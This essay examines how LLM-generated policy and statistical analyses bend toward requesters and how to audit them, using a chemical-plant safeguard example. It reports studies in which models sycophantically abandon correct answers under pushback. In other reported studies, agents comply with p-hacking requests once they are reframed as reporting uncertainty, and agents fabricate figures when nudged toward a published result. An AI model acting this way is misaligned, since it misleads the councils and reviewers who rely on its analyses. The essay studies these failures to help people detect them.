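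Those results all leave out future generations. When Jones adds future people equal in number to the present population, the best share rises from 15.8% to 29.5%. Including future people strengthens the conclusion here, but in some calculations it can reverse the conclusion.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who are alive now. Jones takes the development of AI as given and leaves out its benefits, whereas Bostrom weighs the danger against the chance that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would cure ageing. Suppose people have 40 years left on average without it and 1,400 years if it goes well. Launching at once with a probability x of killing everyone then increases life expectancy if

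(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. The threshold is sensitive to other values. If people care less about later years and discount them at 3%, it falls to about 44%, assuming that the yearly risk of death is constant.

**A pause calculator.** Someone who wanted to know whether to pause AI for ten years could ask an LLM to build a calculator on the same principle. Suppose that launching now carries a 10% risk of extinction, that a pause would lower this to 8%, and that a successful launch would stop all other deaths immediately. About 170,000 people die every day, or 620 million in ten years. With 8 billion people alive, the calculator would compare these expected deaths:

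| | Launch now | Launch after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths during the pause | 0 | 620 million |
| Expected deaths from extinction | 800 million | 590 million |
| Total | 800 million | 1,210 million |

The pause loses by 410 million lives. But extinction would also prevent everyone in later generations from being born. If F is the number of future people whose lives the calculator counts, the pause wins once the two-point reduction in risk is worth more than the extra deaths:

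0.02 × F > 410 million

or F greater than about 21 billion. At today's birth rate, that many people will be born in about 160 years. A user who cares about the next two centuries should therefore prefer the pause, and one who cares only about the living should not, although they agree on every probability.

Population ethicists have long disputed whether to count people who may never exist, and the calculator would exclude them by having no row for them. Users might not notice its other assumptions either. It assumes that the pause lasts exactly ten years and that AI kills everyone or no one, so it can't represent a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity or leaves people alive but powerless. It counts deaths but not suffering, whether from illness that AI might cure or from misery it might cause. A slider for the extinction risk would make the tool seem open to every point of view, but users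 couldn't change any of these assumptions.

### What LLMs choose when nobody tells them

Often the requester supplies no values, which leaves the weighting of outcomes to the model. In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) tested how GPT-4o mini weighs them with a conjoint experiment, a survey method that varies several features of a choice at once to find the weight of each. He paired each of five kinds of economic policy with every mix of high and low forecasts for seven outcomes, which made 640 combinations. The model scored each combination 100 times, from 0 (reject) to 100 (adopt).

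High unemployment lowered the score by 16 points on average. Greater inequality and environmental harm lowered it by 14 each, financial instability by 13, public debt by 9 and inflation by 7. Higher growth raised it by only 3. Chupilkin repeated the test for one policy, a fiscal stimulus, on four other models, and unemployment had the largest effect in all of them. He concludes that the models lean left.

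The ranking partly reflects the sizes of the changes he chose. The high and low growth forecasts were only 1.5 percentage points apart, while inflation ranged over three points, from 2% to 5%. Each percentage point of growth changed the score by about 2 points, and each percentage point of inflation by about 2.4, so the model weighted the two much more equally than the ranking suggests. He also had no human respondents for comparison, and plenty of conservative finance ministers worry about unemployment. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and had to answer with only a number. The experiment does show that they applied fairly stable weights without being asked to.

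*Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany. Each model divided each country's budget six times among 72 items in 12 areas. The models gave pensions about a third of their real share and housing about four times its real share. The researchers suggest that the models reflect what people talk about, such as the housing crisis, more than what governments spend.

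The layout of the task could also explain the low allocation to pensions and the high allocation to housing. Five of the 72 items concerned pensions and seven concerned housing, so a model that gave every item the same amount would have produced the same pattern.

| Area | Equal amount per item | Average of the models | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 6.9% | 14–15% | 40–45% |
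| Health | 15.3% | about 19% | 25–30% |
| Employment | 9.7% | about 11% | 5–6% |
| Housing | 9.7% | 8–9% | 1–3% |

In all four areas, the models' average is closer to the equal split than to the real budget. The comparison is also flawed because the "actual" shares cover only social protection, while the models had to fund education from the same total. Some of the shortfall in pensions was therefore unavoidable. Real budgets also reflect pension promises that governments made decades ago, so they aren't a standard of fairness.

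The differences between models are harder to dismiss. Given the same prompt for Spain, Claude allocated 25.6% to pensions and GPT-4o allocated 7.9%, so ministers using different models would have received different social policies. GPT-4o and DeepSeek also each proposed nearly the same budget for both countries, although the prompts described different problems.

The most widely discussed claim about the values of LLMs is that they value people's lives differently depending on nationality. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people from different countries, and used the choices to calculate a utility for each outcome. They inferred that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it ranked lives in Pakistan above those in China, and both above those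 in the United States.

The size of these exchange rates depends heavily on the method. The researchers assumed that utility rises with the logarithm of the number of people saved, U = a ln N + b. On that curve, the number of people from one country who match a single person from another is

N = e^(d/a)

where d is the difference in utility between saving one person from each country. If a is 0.2, a difference of 0.46 gives a rate of ten to one, and half that difference gives about three to one. A slight but consistent tilt in the answers can thus become a shocking ratio. The models also had to pick one of the two options, so a model that would have called the lives equal had no way to do so.

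These forced choices are also a poor guide to what a model would write in a policy memo, where it would probably look up an official value of a statistical life. If it followed the common practice of adjusting that figure for national income, it would value a death in Pakistan at far less than a death in the United States, reversing the order that Mazeika and colleagues inferred.

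## How the answer bends toward the requester

People who ask a model for a policy memo usually hope for a particular answer, and their wording often reveals which one. A plant manager might write, "The council is trying to force a fourth safeguard on us. Is it worth the cost?" A neighbour might write, "The company won't pay for a fourth safeguard. Is it worth the cost?" The model may give them different memos even though they asked the same question.

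The answer can bend toward the requester in three ways. The model may lean toward the answer the requester seems to want. A stated belief or an assigned role, such as "you are an industry economist", may change the model's choices during the analysis, even if nobody asks for a particular result. Or the requester may run the same request many times and publish the answer they prefer. Better training could reduce the first two problems, but it can't remove the third, because the requester's selection can introduce bias even if each answer is unbiased.

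### Why models lean toward the wanted answer

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to favour what the requester appears to believe or want over what the evidence supports. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that researchers use the word loosely, for agreeing with a false claim, praising the user too much and withholding criticism, which makes test results hard to compare. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) makes a distinction that is useful for policy memos, between an analyst who can't find the truth and one who lets something other than the evidence shape the conclusion. Sycophancy is the second kind of failure, so a more capable model isn't automatically less sycophantic.

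One cause is training on human approval. Developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train the model to give the kind that people prefer. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) describe how this feedback can favour answers that match a user's beliefs over true ones.

Even a slight preference could have a large effect. Suppose that when two answers are otherwise equally good, evaluators choose the one that agrees with the user 55% of the time. In the standard model of such comparisons, the agreeable answer then has a reward advantage of

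ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.2

If training fully optimises a reward that is 0.2 higher for the agreeable answer, it multiplies the odds of that answer by e^(0.2/β), where β measures how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. With β = 0.1, the odds rise 7.4-fold, so a model that used to agree half the time would agree 88% of the time. Real training doesn't follow this formula exactly, and developers can also train against flattery.

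AI companies have a commercial reason not to reduce sycophancy too far. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people discussed real conflicts in their lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and more eager to keep using it.

A long conversation history can lead a model to mirror the user's viewpoints, according to MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* (2026). A campaigner who has complained about the plant for weeks might therefore get a memo more favorable to their side than a stranger who types the same request.

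### Pushback and selective evidence

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite a test in which older models from seven families agreed with a wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average after a remark like "I believe the answer is X". Reasoning hasn't eliminated the problem. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* reports that GPT-5.2, on a high reasoning setting, was sycophantic in 36% of trials with self-contradictory maths problems.

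A requester who gets an unwelcome number will often dispute it. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) asked six models whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. The models changed 4–11% of their answers when the user asked "Are you sure?" and 15–34% when the user flatly disagreed. On average, they went from right to wrong in 19.4% of trials and from wrong to right in 6.1%.

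Jittham concludes that models become more sycophantic when they work as agents, but the experiment is weak evidence for that. The models used no tools, did no planning and were all several generations old, and the extra "scaffolding" consisted of one or two further messages. The figures are also inconsistent. Those two rates would lower accuracy by about 13 points, but the reported fall is 6.3. The headline result is a 12.8-point increase in the share of reviews the models called genuine, but averaging the results for each model gives an increase of about 11 points.

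The finding about pushback is still relevant to anyone who drafts a memo over several messages. A manager who answers every high estimate with "that seems too high" and accepts every low one has pushed in only one direction, perhaps without noticing.

A model can also mislead through its choice of examples, without saying anything false. Batista and Griffiths had 557 people try to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers are even. In each round, a participant proposed a rule and the chatbot, GPT-5.1, supplied another sequence. When the sequences came from a random list, 29.5% of participants found the rule. With the chatbot's normal behaviour, 5.9% did. With a version told to make people feel clever, but given no instructions about the examples, 11.8% did.

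The proposed explanation is that the chatbot picks examples that fit the person's guess. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" sees 8-10-12 and becomes more confident. But the chatbot would have produced that example whether the guess was right or wrong, so the example is no evidence for the guess. Similarly, a manager who mentions that fourth safeguards are usually redundant may receive five true examples of redundant safeguards and learn nothing about how common they are.

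### Changed facts and changed tone

An answer can sound more favourable to the requester without becoming less accurate. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, tried to measure favourability and accuracy separately. They gave an LLM summaries of four invented studies. One had found a real effect, one had an apparent effect that failed a check, one was large enough to show convincingly that there was no effect, and one was too small to support a conclusion. Each summary came with one of four instructions: to be neutral, to be completely honest, to be "as brutally critical as possible", or to search hard for anything significant. They ran each combination 30 times, and a second LLM compared the 480 answers with the correct interpretation.

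| Share of answers that misstated the finding | Neutral | Honest | Brutally critical | Seeking significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| Effect that failed a check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Convincing absence of effect | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Study too small to tell | 3% | 13% | 70% | 100% |

When told to be brutally critical, the model nearly always cast unwarranted doubt on a real effect, even though the instruction didn't call for anything untrue. A company that wanted to dismiss a safeguard's benefits could give the same instruction and call it rigour.

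The 100% figure is stranger because the model erred in the opposite direction from the one requested. When told to look for signs of an effect in a study too small to show one, it usually declined to claim an effect, but then described the study as good evidence that there was none. Framing can therefore cause errors other than sycophancy.

The tone of the answers changed far more often than the facts. Under the critical instruction, the judge found a harsher or more defensive tone in 83–100% of answers for every kind of study, even the kind where no answer misstated the finding. The tone labels are less reliable than the factual ones, because the judge was supposed to mark a change as "tone only" only when the conclusion was still correct, yet it gave that label to every critical answer about the real effect, 97% of which it had also marked as factually wrong.

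### Beliefs and analytic choices

Analysts with no wish to please anyone still get different results from the same data, because they can choose among a range of defensible methods, which is called analytic flexibility. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a project in which 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of this, and nine did not. In another project, 73 teams used identical survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

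George Borjas and Nate Breznau later reanalysed the immigration project and found that teams that opposed immigration tended to conclude that it reduced support for the welfare state, while teams that favoured it tended to conclude the reverse. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) reports that the two sides' estimates differed by 0.028 on average among the 42 teams with a stated position.

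The strength of the evidence that analysts' politics influence their results itself depends on an analytic choice, which groups to compare. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) compared the third of teams most opposed to immigration with the middle third, instead of with its supporters. The average estimates were −0.013 and −0.001 standard deviations, a difference in the same direction as in the comparison with supporters. In each group, only two of 24 teams concluded that immigration reduces support. Bertran and colleagues also cite the original study as finding no strong association between researchers' prior beliefs and their results.

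Miao and colleagues tested whether a stated belief affects AI agents in the same way. They used four disputed questions: whether immigration changes public backing for the welfare state, whether drinking coffee is good or bad for people, whether teenagers' mental health suffers from social media, and whether body weight depends on the balance between two groups of gut bacteria. For each question, 20 agents received a paragraph expressing one view and 20 received one expressing the opposing view. All had the same data and the same instruction to analyse it rigorously, and nobody asked for a particular result. Each agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and then chose one of the 100 to report.

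In all four fields, the reported results moved toward the assigned belief. On immigration, the two sides' estimates differed by 0.020, or 72% of the gap between the human teams. The researchers then shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with people's attitudes. The two sides' estimates still differed by 0.008, which could only have come from the agents' choices.

According to the agents' logs, those with opposing beliefs had nearly the same results after the first round. The gap grew as they reacted to what they had found, and again when each agent picked its final report. Two agents, for example, found almost identical negative associations between immigration and support for welfare. The one with the anti-immigration belief noted that the results were "consistently negative". The other wrote that the method "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and added controls.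 A competent analyst could have written either sentence, but the bias came from checking a result more closely only when it was unwelcome.

Most of the reports passed review. An AI reviewer passed 86% of them, with no significant difference between the two sides. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics read summaries of 40 reports, three reviewers to each, and at least two of the three found no major error in 31. The three often disagreed, so a pass isn't strong proof of quality. But a reader who checks one report for mistakes is unlikely to detect that its author had 99 others to choose from.

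Alizadeh and colleagues found no such effect with the same immigration data. They ran Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) 20 times each, with and without an opening statement that the analyst "believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies". Both agents' average estimates barely moved, from −0.008 to −0.007. Claude Code concluded in favour of the hypothesis in five runs with the statement, up from two without it, and Codex did so in four, up from three. These increases could easily be due to chance.

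Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none. Miao's agents also used an older model. Perhaps most important, Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates an agent produced, whereas Miao and colleagues measured the single estimate it selected to report. A policy memo usually has one headline figure, so it more closely resembles what Miao and colleagues measured.

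### Requests to look for support

Asking an AI agent for analyses that support a hypothesis sways its conclusion much more than calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible, which has a modest effect. Bertran and colleagues found this in 4,946 analyses run with two Claude and two Qwen models on three datasets. Their prompts fixed the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, and varied only the attitude toward the hypothesis. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher under a prompt that openly encouraged p-hacking (trying analyses until one gives a significant result) than under the most sceptical prompt, by 34 percentage points on a question about television news and by 66 on a trial of AI coding tools.

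An LLM auditor that read the full log of each run rejected 23% of runs with a neutral prompt and 57% of runs with the strongest prompt. The rejection rate is a useful warning signal, but auditing didn't solve the problem, because the results of the remaining valid runs still shifted with the prompt.

Models do refuse some of these requests. Asher and colleagues (2026), whose study Balani and Panda summarise, gave Claude Code and Codex data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect, and pressed them increasingly hard for significant results. The agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts, and the agents refused direct requests for significant results as scientific misconduct. But when the prompt described the search for such results as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents complied and worked systematically through alternative analyses.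 They inflated the results most where the study's design left the most choices.

Alizadeh and colleagues used a request that sounded just as respectable. They told agents to try other "analytically defensible approaches" and report whichever results best fitted the claim that immigration makes people less willing to back social policy. The request had little effect on Codex, which concluded in favour of the hypothesis in five of 20 runs instead of three, but Claude Code did so in 18 instead of two.

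Claude Code's estimates changed much less than its conclusions. The share of estimates that were negative and significant rose only from 18.7% to 26%. The bigger change was in how the agent got from the estimates to a verdict. Under the ordinary prompt, it quoted a rule it had set in advance in half of its conclusions, for example that at least four of six outcomes had to show a significant fall. Under the new prompt, it did so in only two of 20. In twelve runs it gave no explicit criterion, and in at least ten of those it declared the hypothesis supported. A plant memo could go wrong in the same way, with a sound table of costs and benefits followed by a recommendation that the table doesn't support.

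Sometimes AI agents under this pressure invent numbers. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Claude Code and Codex tried to reproduce published results and in some cases correctly reported that they couldn't complete the analysis. When prompts nudged them toward the published result, both agents dropped that assessment and fabricated plausible outputs, filling the gaps with figures from the paper they were supposed to be checking.

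### Publishing the run that suits

Suppose the council has no supplier's quote and asks an LLM what the fourth safeguard would cost each year. The answers vary from run to run, but no single run is biased toward either side. The answers follow a log-normal distribution (their logarithms follow a bell curve) with a median of $3 million and a log standard deviation of 0.8.

Someone who wants a high figure runs the request 20 times and keeps the highest. To find the typical result, let F be the chance that one run falls below some amount M. The chance that all 20 do is F²⁰, and M is the median of the highest figure when this equals one half:

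F = 0.5^(1/20) ≈ 0.966

On a bell curve, 96.6% of values lie below the point 1.82 standard deviations above the middle, so

M = $3 million × e^(0.8 × 1.82) ≈ $13 million

By the same reasoning, the lowest of 20 runs is typically about $700,000. Miao and colleagues' analyses cost about $1.68 each and took about 15 minutes. At that price, 20 runs cost about $34, so a requester can greatly distort the estimate for little money by choosing which run to report.

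| Runs | Typical lowest | Typical highest | Cost of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 million | $3 million | $1.68 |
| 5 | $1.2 million | $7.4 million | $8 |
| 20 | $0.7 million | $13 million | $34 |
| 100 | $0.4 million | $22 million | $168 |

A log standard deviation of 0.8 is close to the spread in Rinehart's estimates of the cost of AB 1018 per firm. Those estimates varied 13.4-fold across four models and two kinds of firm, about as much as eight draws from a log-normal distribution with a log standard deviation of 0.9 typically would. Repeats of a single prompt may vary less, but a requester shopping for a number can change the model and the wording too. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 18 models to label texts for 37 tasks from published social science in *Large Language Model Hacking*, which Balani and Panda also describe. The choice of model and prompt was enough to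 reverse some of the statistical conclusions.

Choosing which run to present can also decide the recommendation. With a common cause of failure and the other harms included, the safeguard was worth about $4.8 million a year. In about 28% of the runs, the estimated cost would be higher than that, and the memo would recommend against the safeguard. Among 20 runs, an opponent can expect to find five or six memos against the safeguard, and a supporter can expect 14 or 15 in favor.

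The requester may not see this as cheating. Someone who thinks $3 million sounds too low may assume that the estimate left something out, reword the request and try again, then stop when the answer looks right. If only figures above $8 million look right, each run has an 11% chance of ending the search, so the search takes about nine runs and costs $15 on average. The person may sincerely believe that the first eight answers contained mistakes, and may be able to name one in each.

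A requester who wanted to be fair could run the request 20 times and publish the median, which would usually fall between about $2.4 million and $3.8 million. Taking the median removes most of the luck of a single run, but not any error that all the runs share.

### Whether newer models do better

Newer models seem to be less swayed by stated beliefs. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, November 2026) reports that the latest models appear to have become robust to being steered with personas. If so, Miao and colleagues' result may already be out of date. That would also fit with Alizadeh and colleagues' finding of no effect in models newer than Miao's.

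The same paper reports a worse problem when agents search for results. Four leading agents were given simulated data in which every true effect was zero and were asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". By convention, a result is significant when its p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there is no effect, is 5% or less. An analysis fixed in advance would therefore produce a false finding about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%. The highest rate among the four agents was 98%.

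For scale, an analyst who runs k independent tests on such data finds at least one significant result with probability

1 − 0.95^k

If there is no real effect, the chance that at least one independent test comes out significant at the 5% level is 54% with about 15 tests and 88% with about 41. The agents' tests weren't independent, so 15 and 41 aren't estimates of how many they ran. The prompt didn't say which effect to find, and many people would consider it an innocent request.

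Gunsilius and colleagues also measured how much an agent's choice of analysis depends on the result. They gave the agent many smaller samples of the data and counted how often it chose its original analysis again. Then they took the rate at which it did so on samples where that analysis looked at least as significant as before, and divided it by the overall rate. A ratio of 1 means the agent would have chosen the analysis anyway. If the ratio is higher, the reported p-value is too small by that factor.

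The ratios differ greatly between models and tasks. On data from a famous study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol's ratio was nearly 2, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time. On the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search and still had a ratio of 2.42, which would turn a reported p-value of 0.03 into about 0.07. Some agents tried to correct for the number of analyses they had considered, but this didn't work because the list of those analyses also depended on what they had seen in the data.

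This method holds the request fixed, so it measures only selection by the agent. It can't detect a person who discarded 19 finished reports.

Simple changes to a prompt can reduce the bias toward the requester. In Balani and Panda's experiment, the model almost never misstated a finding when the request was neutral. Demanding complete honesty didn't help, and on the small study the errors rose from one answer in 30 to four, though that could be chance. The UK's AI Security Institute has studied turning statements into questions as a way to reduce sycophancy. It tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with prompts that had the same content but differed in form, in how certain the user sounded and in whether they were in the first or third person ("I believe" or "the user believes"). In the plant example, the requester would ask "Is a fourth safeguard worth its cost?" instead of saying "I'm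 convinced the fourth safeguard is a waste of money." This only helps requesters who want an unbiased answer.

### When one-sidedness is legitimate

A lawyer's brief argues one side without deceiving the judge, who knows who paid for it and will also read the other side's brief. An LLM can reasonably do the same job. If a trade association asks for the best case against a fourth safeguard, a balanced essay would be a poor answer. The model can choose which true arguments to emphasise and can adopt the client's values, such as giving little weight to harms outside the region, as long as the text states those values.

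A model writing for one side should still get the facts right. If the maintenance records show a 5% failure rate, the association's memo shouldn't say 2%, and if the model has read that the three safeguards share a power supply, it shouldn't multiply their failure rates as if the safeguards failed independently. Experts disagree about some other inputs, such as the share of failures that have a common cause. An advocate who uses 5% for that share, where engineers often start from 10%, isn't lying but should tell readers that the figure is at the low end.

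The same text could be fair when labelled a submission from the plant's owner and misleading when labelled an "independent AI analysis". Readers give a neutral estimate more weight because they assume its author would have published a different result if the analysis had produced one. Choosing the highest of 20 runs makes that assumption false, so the chosen memo misleads even when every sentence in it is accurate.

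Adversarial debate could correct this bias if the other side does the same, which AI makes more plausible because a residents' group can afford $34 as easily as a chemical company can. If both sides pick from 20 runs, the council will see estimates of about $13 million and $700,000. Their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is $3 million, which is exactly the median, but a council that splits the difference will arrive at almost $7 million. The correction also fails if one side runs the request more often than the other, or if nobody speaks for the people who would benefit, which is common when the benefits are small and spread over many people.

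Models can't reliably distinguish advocacy from deception from the request alone. Asking for the full range of defensible estimates is good practice, but it is also close to the wording that got past the refusals in Asher and colleagues' study. The answer becomes misleading if the requester publishes only the top end of the range. A model that would refuse to exaggerate the cost of a safeguard can still give an honest estimate of $13 million without being able to detect that the requester has already discarded 19 lower ones.

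## How to audit an AI-made analysis

The plant memo gives a council one recommendation and no indication of what would have changed it. An audit looks for the assumptions that would change the recommendation if they were different. The eight steps below start with the records and factual inputs, then cover structure, scope and values, and end with tests of the model itself.

Much of this comes from sensitivity auditing, which Andrea Saltelli and three colleagues proposed in 2013 for mathematical models that governments use to justify policy. Ordinary sensitivity analysis changes a model's inputs or structure to see how far the result moves. Saltelli also wanted auditors to ask who commissioned the model, which assumptions its makers left unstated, and whether the decimal places are there to impress. One of his rules is to do the right sums, which means checking that a model addresses the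 right question even when its arithmetic is correct, as it is in the plant memo.

### 1. Get the records

The auditor asks whoever requested the analysis for the prompts, the exact model version, the full transcript, any code and files, and the number of runs, including discarded ones. This is a reasonable request. In *AI-Generated Economics Papers*, Furman (2026) posts the verbatim prompt and replication files for papers from his Paperwright system. Each paper comes from a single unattended run, and the system time-stamps its analysis plan before it has any results.

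A transcript can reveal things the finished text may leave out, such as a leading question, a file that failed to open, or an estimate the model tried and dropped. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) describes a study that found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers, and presents it as a warning about checking only the final manuscript.

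The number of runs is the weakest item, because the auditor has only the requester's word for it. Step 7 includes a partial check.

### 2. Trace every input

Next, the auditor lists every number in the analysis with its source and marks the model's guesses. Suppose the plant memo's transcript shows that the $4 million comes from a supplier's quote, the two occasions a year from the plant's log, the 5% from six failures in 120 tests, and the $10 million from rounding an official value. The 20 deaths and the 95% effectiveness are the model's guesses, so the auditor marks those two.

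The auditor can then work out how wrong each guess would have to be to change the conclusion. If the memo is otherwise right, a release would have to kill about 1,700 people before the fourth safeguard was worth buying, so whether the true figure is 10 or 40 doesn't affect the decision. If the safeguards share a cause of failure, however, 42 deaths would be enough. The 95% matters even less at this stage, since raising it to 100% would add only about 5% to the benefit.

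Tracing figures to their sources exposes those that are invented, outdated or borrowed, but it can't reveal figures the analysis left out. Even a figure from an excellent source may describe a different kind of valve from the one in question.

### 3. Redo the arithmetic

This step needs a spreadsheet or a short program, written without looking at the original code. The auditor should also write the unit beside every number, because the arithmetic can be correct even when the quantities shouldn't be combined. Rinehart's ten-year totals, for example, seem to count the decade twice.

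For longer studies, a second AI agent can do the recalculation. In *What I Learned Running a Hundred-Page Empirical Study With AI*, Wallsten (2026) describes a report on six broadband subsidy programmes that took him two weeks instead of a year. Claude assembled the data, ran the regressions and drafted text. OpenAI's Codex then wrote its own code to re-estimate every family of regressions, and 561 of the 563 numbers in the tables matched. The other two had rounding errors from converting coefficients to percentages.

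That is an excellent result for the calculations. But Codex used the same research design and started from the data Claude had assembled, though it also checked substantial parts of how Claude had built them. If Wallsten had chosen a poor comparison group, both agents could still have agreed on all 563 numbers. He reviewed those design choices himself and read some, but not all, of the code.

The plant memo passes this step without a single correction.

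### 4. Replace independence with a range

When an analysis multiplies probabilities, the auditor first calculates the lowest and highest results that any dependence between the events could produce, which requires no knowledge of the equipment. If the advice is the same at both bounds, the auditor doesn't need to examine dependence further. For the plant memo, the bounds put the yearly benefit of the fourth safeguard anywhere from zero to $19 million, so the auditor still needs to examine it.

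The auditor then needs a list of what the safeguards share, such as power, software, maintenance crew or location. Drawings help, but someone who has walked round the plant is a better source, because drawings often omit later changes like rerouted cables. The list should also cover the proposed safeguard. If a tenth of failures have a shared cause (β = 0.1), that safeguard's benefit is $1.9 million when it is separate from the others and $35,000 when it isn't.

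This step corrects the plant memo's biggest error. But it won't reveal a shared cause that nobody has thought of, and β is itself usually set by convention.

### 5. Find the break-even size of what is missing

The auditor compares the effects mentioned in the text with those counted in the total, then asks the people who would bear the consequences (residents, the hospital, the insurer, the plant's operators) what other effects should be counted. Both costs and benefits need this check.

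The auditor does not need to estimate each item at first and can start from the combined break-even figure, which is about $213 million per release with the common cause included. If that figure had been $16 billion, as it was under independence, the auditor could have stopped there.

Some effects will still be missing because none of the people consulted thought of them. The auditor should also watch for people who pad the list, and check that nobody has counted the same loss twice, as both lost production and lost profit.

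### 6. Change the value choices

Here the auditor needs a list of the values that the people in the dispute hold. The auditor can then show each person what follows from their own view, but can't establish which value is correct. The Department of Transportation's $14.2 million per life is an obvious alternative to the memo's $10 million. Discounting makes no difference in this case, but an auditor of a climate rule would have to try several discount rates.

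Some views don't fit into the calculation. A neighbour may believe that the company has no right to impose a risk of death to save money, however much it would save. Raising the value assigned to a life doesn't represent that view, so the audit should report it in words.

### 7. Run the request again

The auditor repeats the original request, then a neutral version, then one written from the opposing side, and gives all three to models from other companies. Experiments have shown that a requester's framing can change a model's answer, and this step measures how much it changed the answer being audited. It also measures the spread between runs, which can be large even when nobody is trying to influence the result. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, redid a published study that used an LLM to imitate survey respondents. Across 66 defensible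 set-ups, the correlation with the pattern of real people's answers ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. Reporting only one set-up could have made the method look nearly useless or rather good. The audit should therefore report the whole distribution of results, including how many runs recommended each course of action.

Reruns can also show whether a requester probably picked a favourable answer. Suppose an opponent of the safeguard submits an LLM's estimate of its cost, and the auditor runs the same prompt 19 more times on the same model version. If the opponent submitted the only run, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it will be the highest 5% of the time. If the opponent kept the highest of 20 runs, there are now 39 runs in all, and the submitted figure is the highest of them unless one of the auditor's 19 beats it. The chance that it comes out on top is

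20 / 39 ≈ 51%

The check therefore catches this kind of selection about half the time, for about $32 at the price of the analyses by Miao and colleagues. More reruns help only a little. Even with unlimited runs, the best of 20 falls in the top 5% of the distribution only

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

of the time. A high ranking is a reason to ask for the other runs, and it isn't proof that they exist.

**Committing in advance.** Preregistration, which means publicly committing to an analysis before seeing the data, is a stronger defence against selection. The usual form doesn't work with an LLM, because anyone can try out prompts privately and then "preregister" the one that gave the result they wanted. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes committing to a model that doesn't exist yet. The researcher settles the procedure on current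 models, then publishes the exact prompts, settings, tests and rules for discarding bad output, along with the criteria for which future models qualify. The researcher then runs the analysis on the first qualifying model to be released, and that result is the one that counts.

The test used two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models classified peer reviews from 2020 as human-written or AI-generated. In the other, they judged which of two days of eating had fewer calories. Across 20 models and 11 prompts and settings, 23 combinations produced a false effect in the first task, and 17 of those effects disappeared on the next model. In the second task, 32 of 44 false effects disappeared. The median wait for a new model was 10.3 days.

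The second result is less impressive than it looks, because it may show mostly that luck doesn't repeat. Thomas and colleagues counted a false effect whenever a model chose the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs. A model that guessed would reach 53 about 31% of the time, so a set-up that produced a false effect by luck would fail to produce one on the next model about 69% of the time. The measured failure rate, 73%, is close to that. The result is still useful, because a person who picks the most favorable of several runs is exploiting luck.

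A council voting on Thursday can't wait for a new model, but a regulator with a six-month timetable could. Preregistration and reruns won't catch an error that all models share. If every model makes the mistake of multiplying the three failure rates, all 60 runs will give a risk of 0.0125%.

### 8. Test against known outcomes

No one can check the plant memo's release rate against experience, because thirty years without a release are consistent with almost any rate. The memo's individual estimates are easier to test. The auditor could ask the same model to estimate the failure rates of twenty other valves that have maintenance records, or the evacuation costs of past accidents, and compare its answers with the actual figures.

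The test is fair only if the answers weren't in the model's training data. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, call this condition "no training leakage", and report that LLMs appear to have trained on economic datasets that researchers might use for such tests. Using unpublished records, or records newer than the model, avoids the problem. The paper also warns against assuming that a model that does well on one kind of task will do well on another, as people do when they judge a person by exam results. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026) tests whether models can work out American households' taxes and benefits. The best model gave exact answers 95.0% of the time, at a cost of under three cents per household. This is good evidence about tax calculations, at least as PolicyEngine's own software does them, but almost no evidence about analyses of toxic releases.

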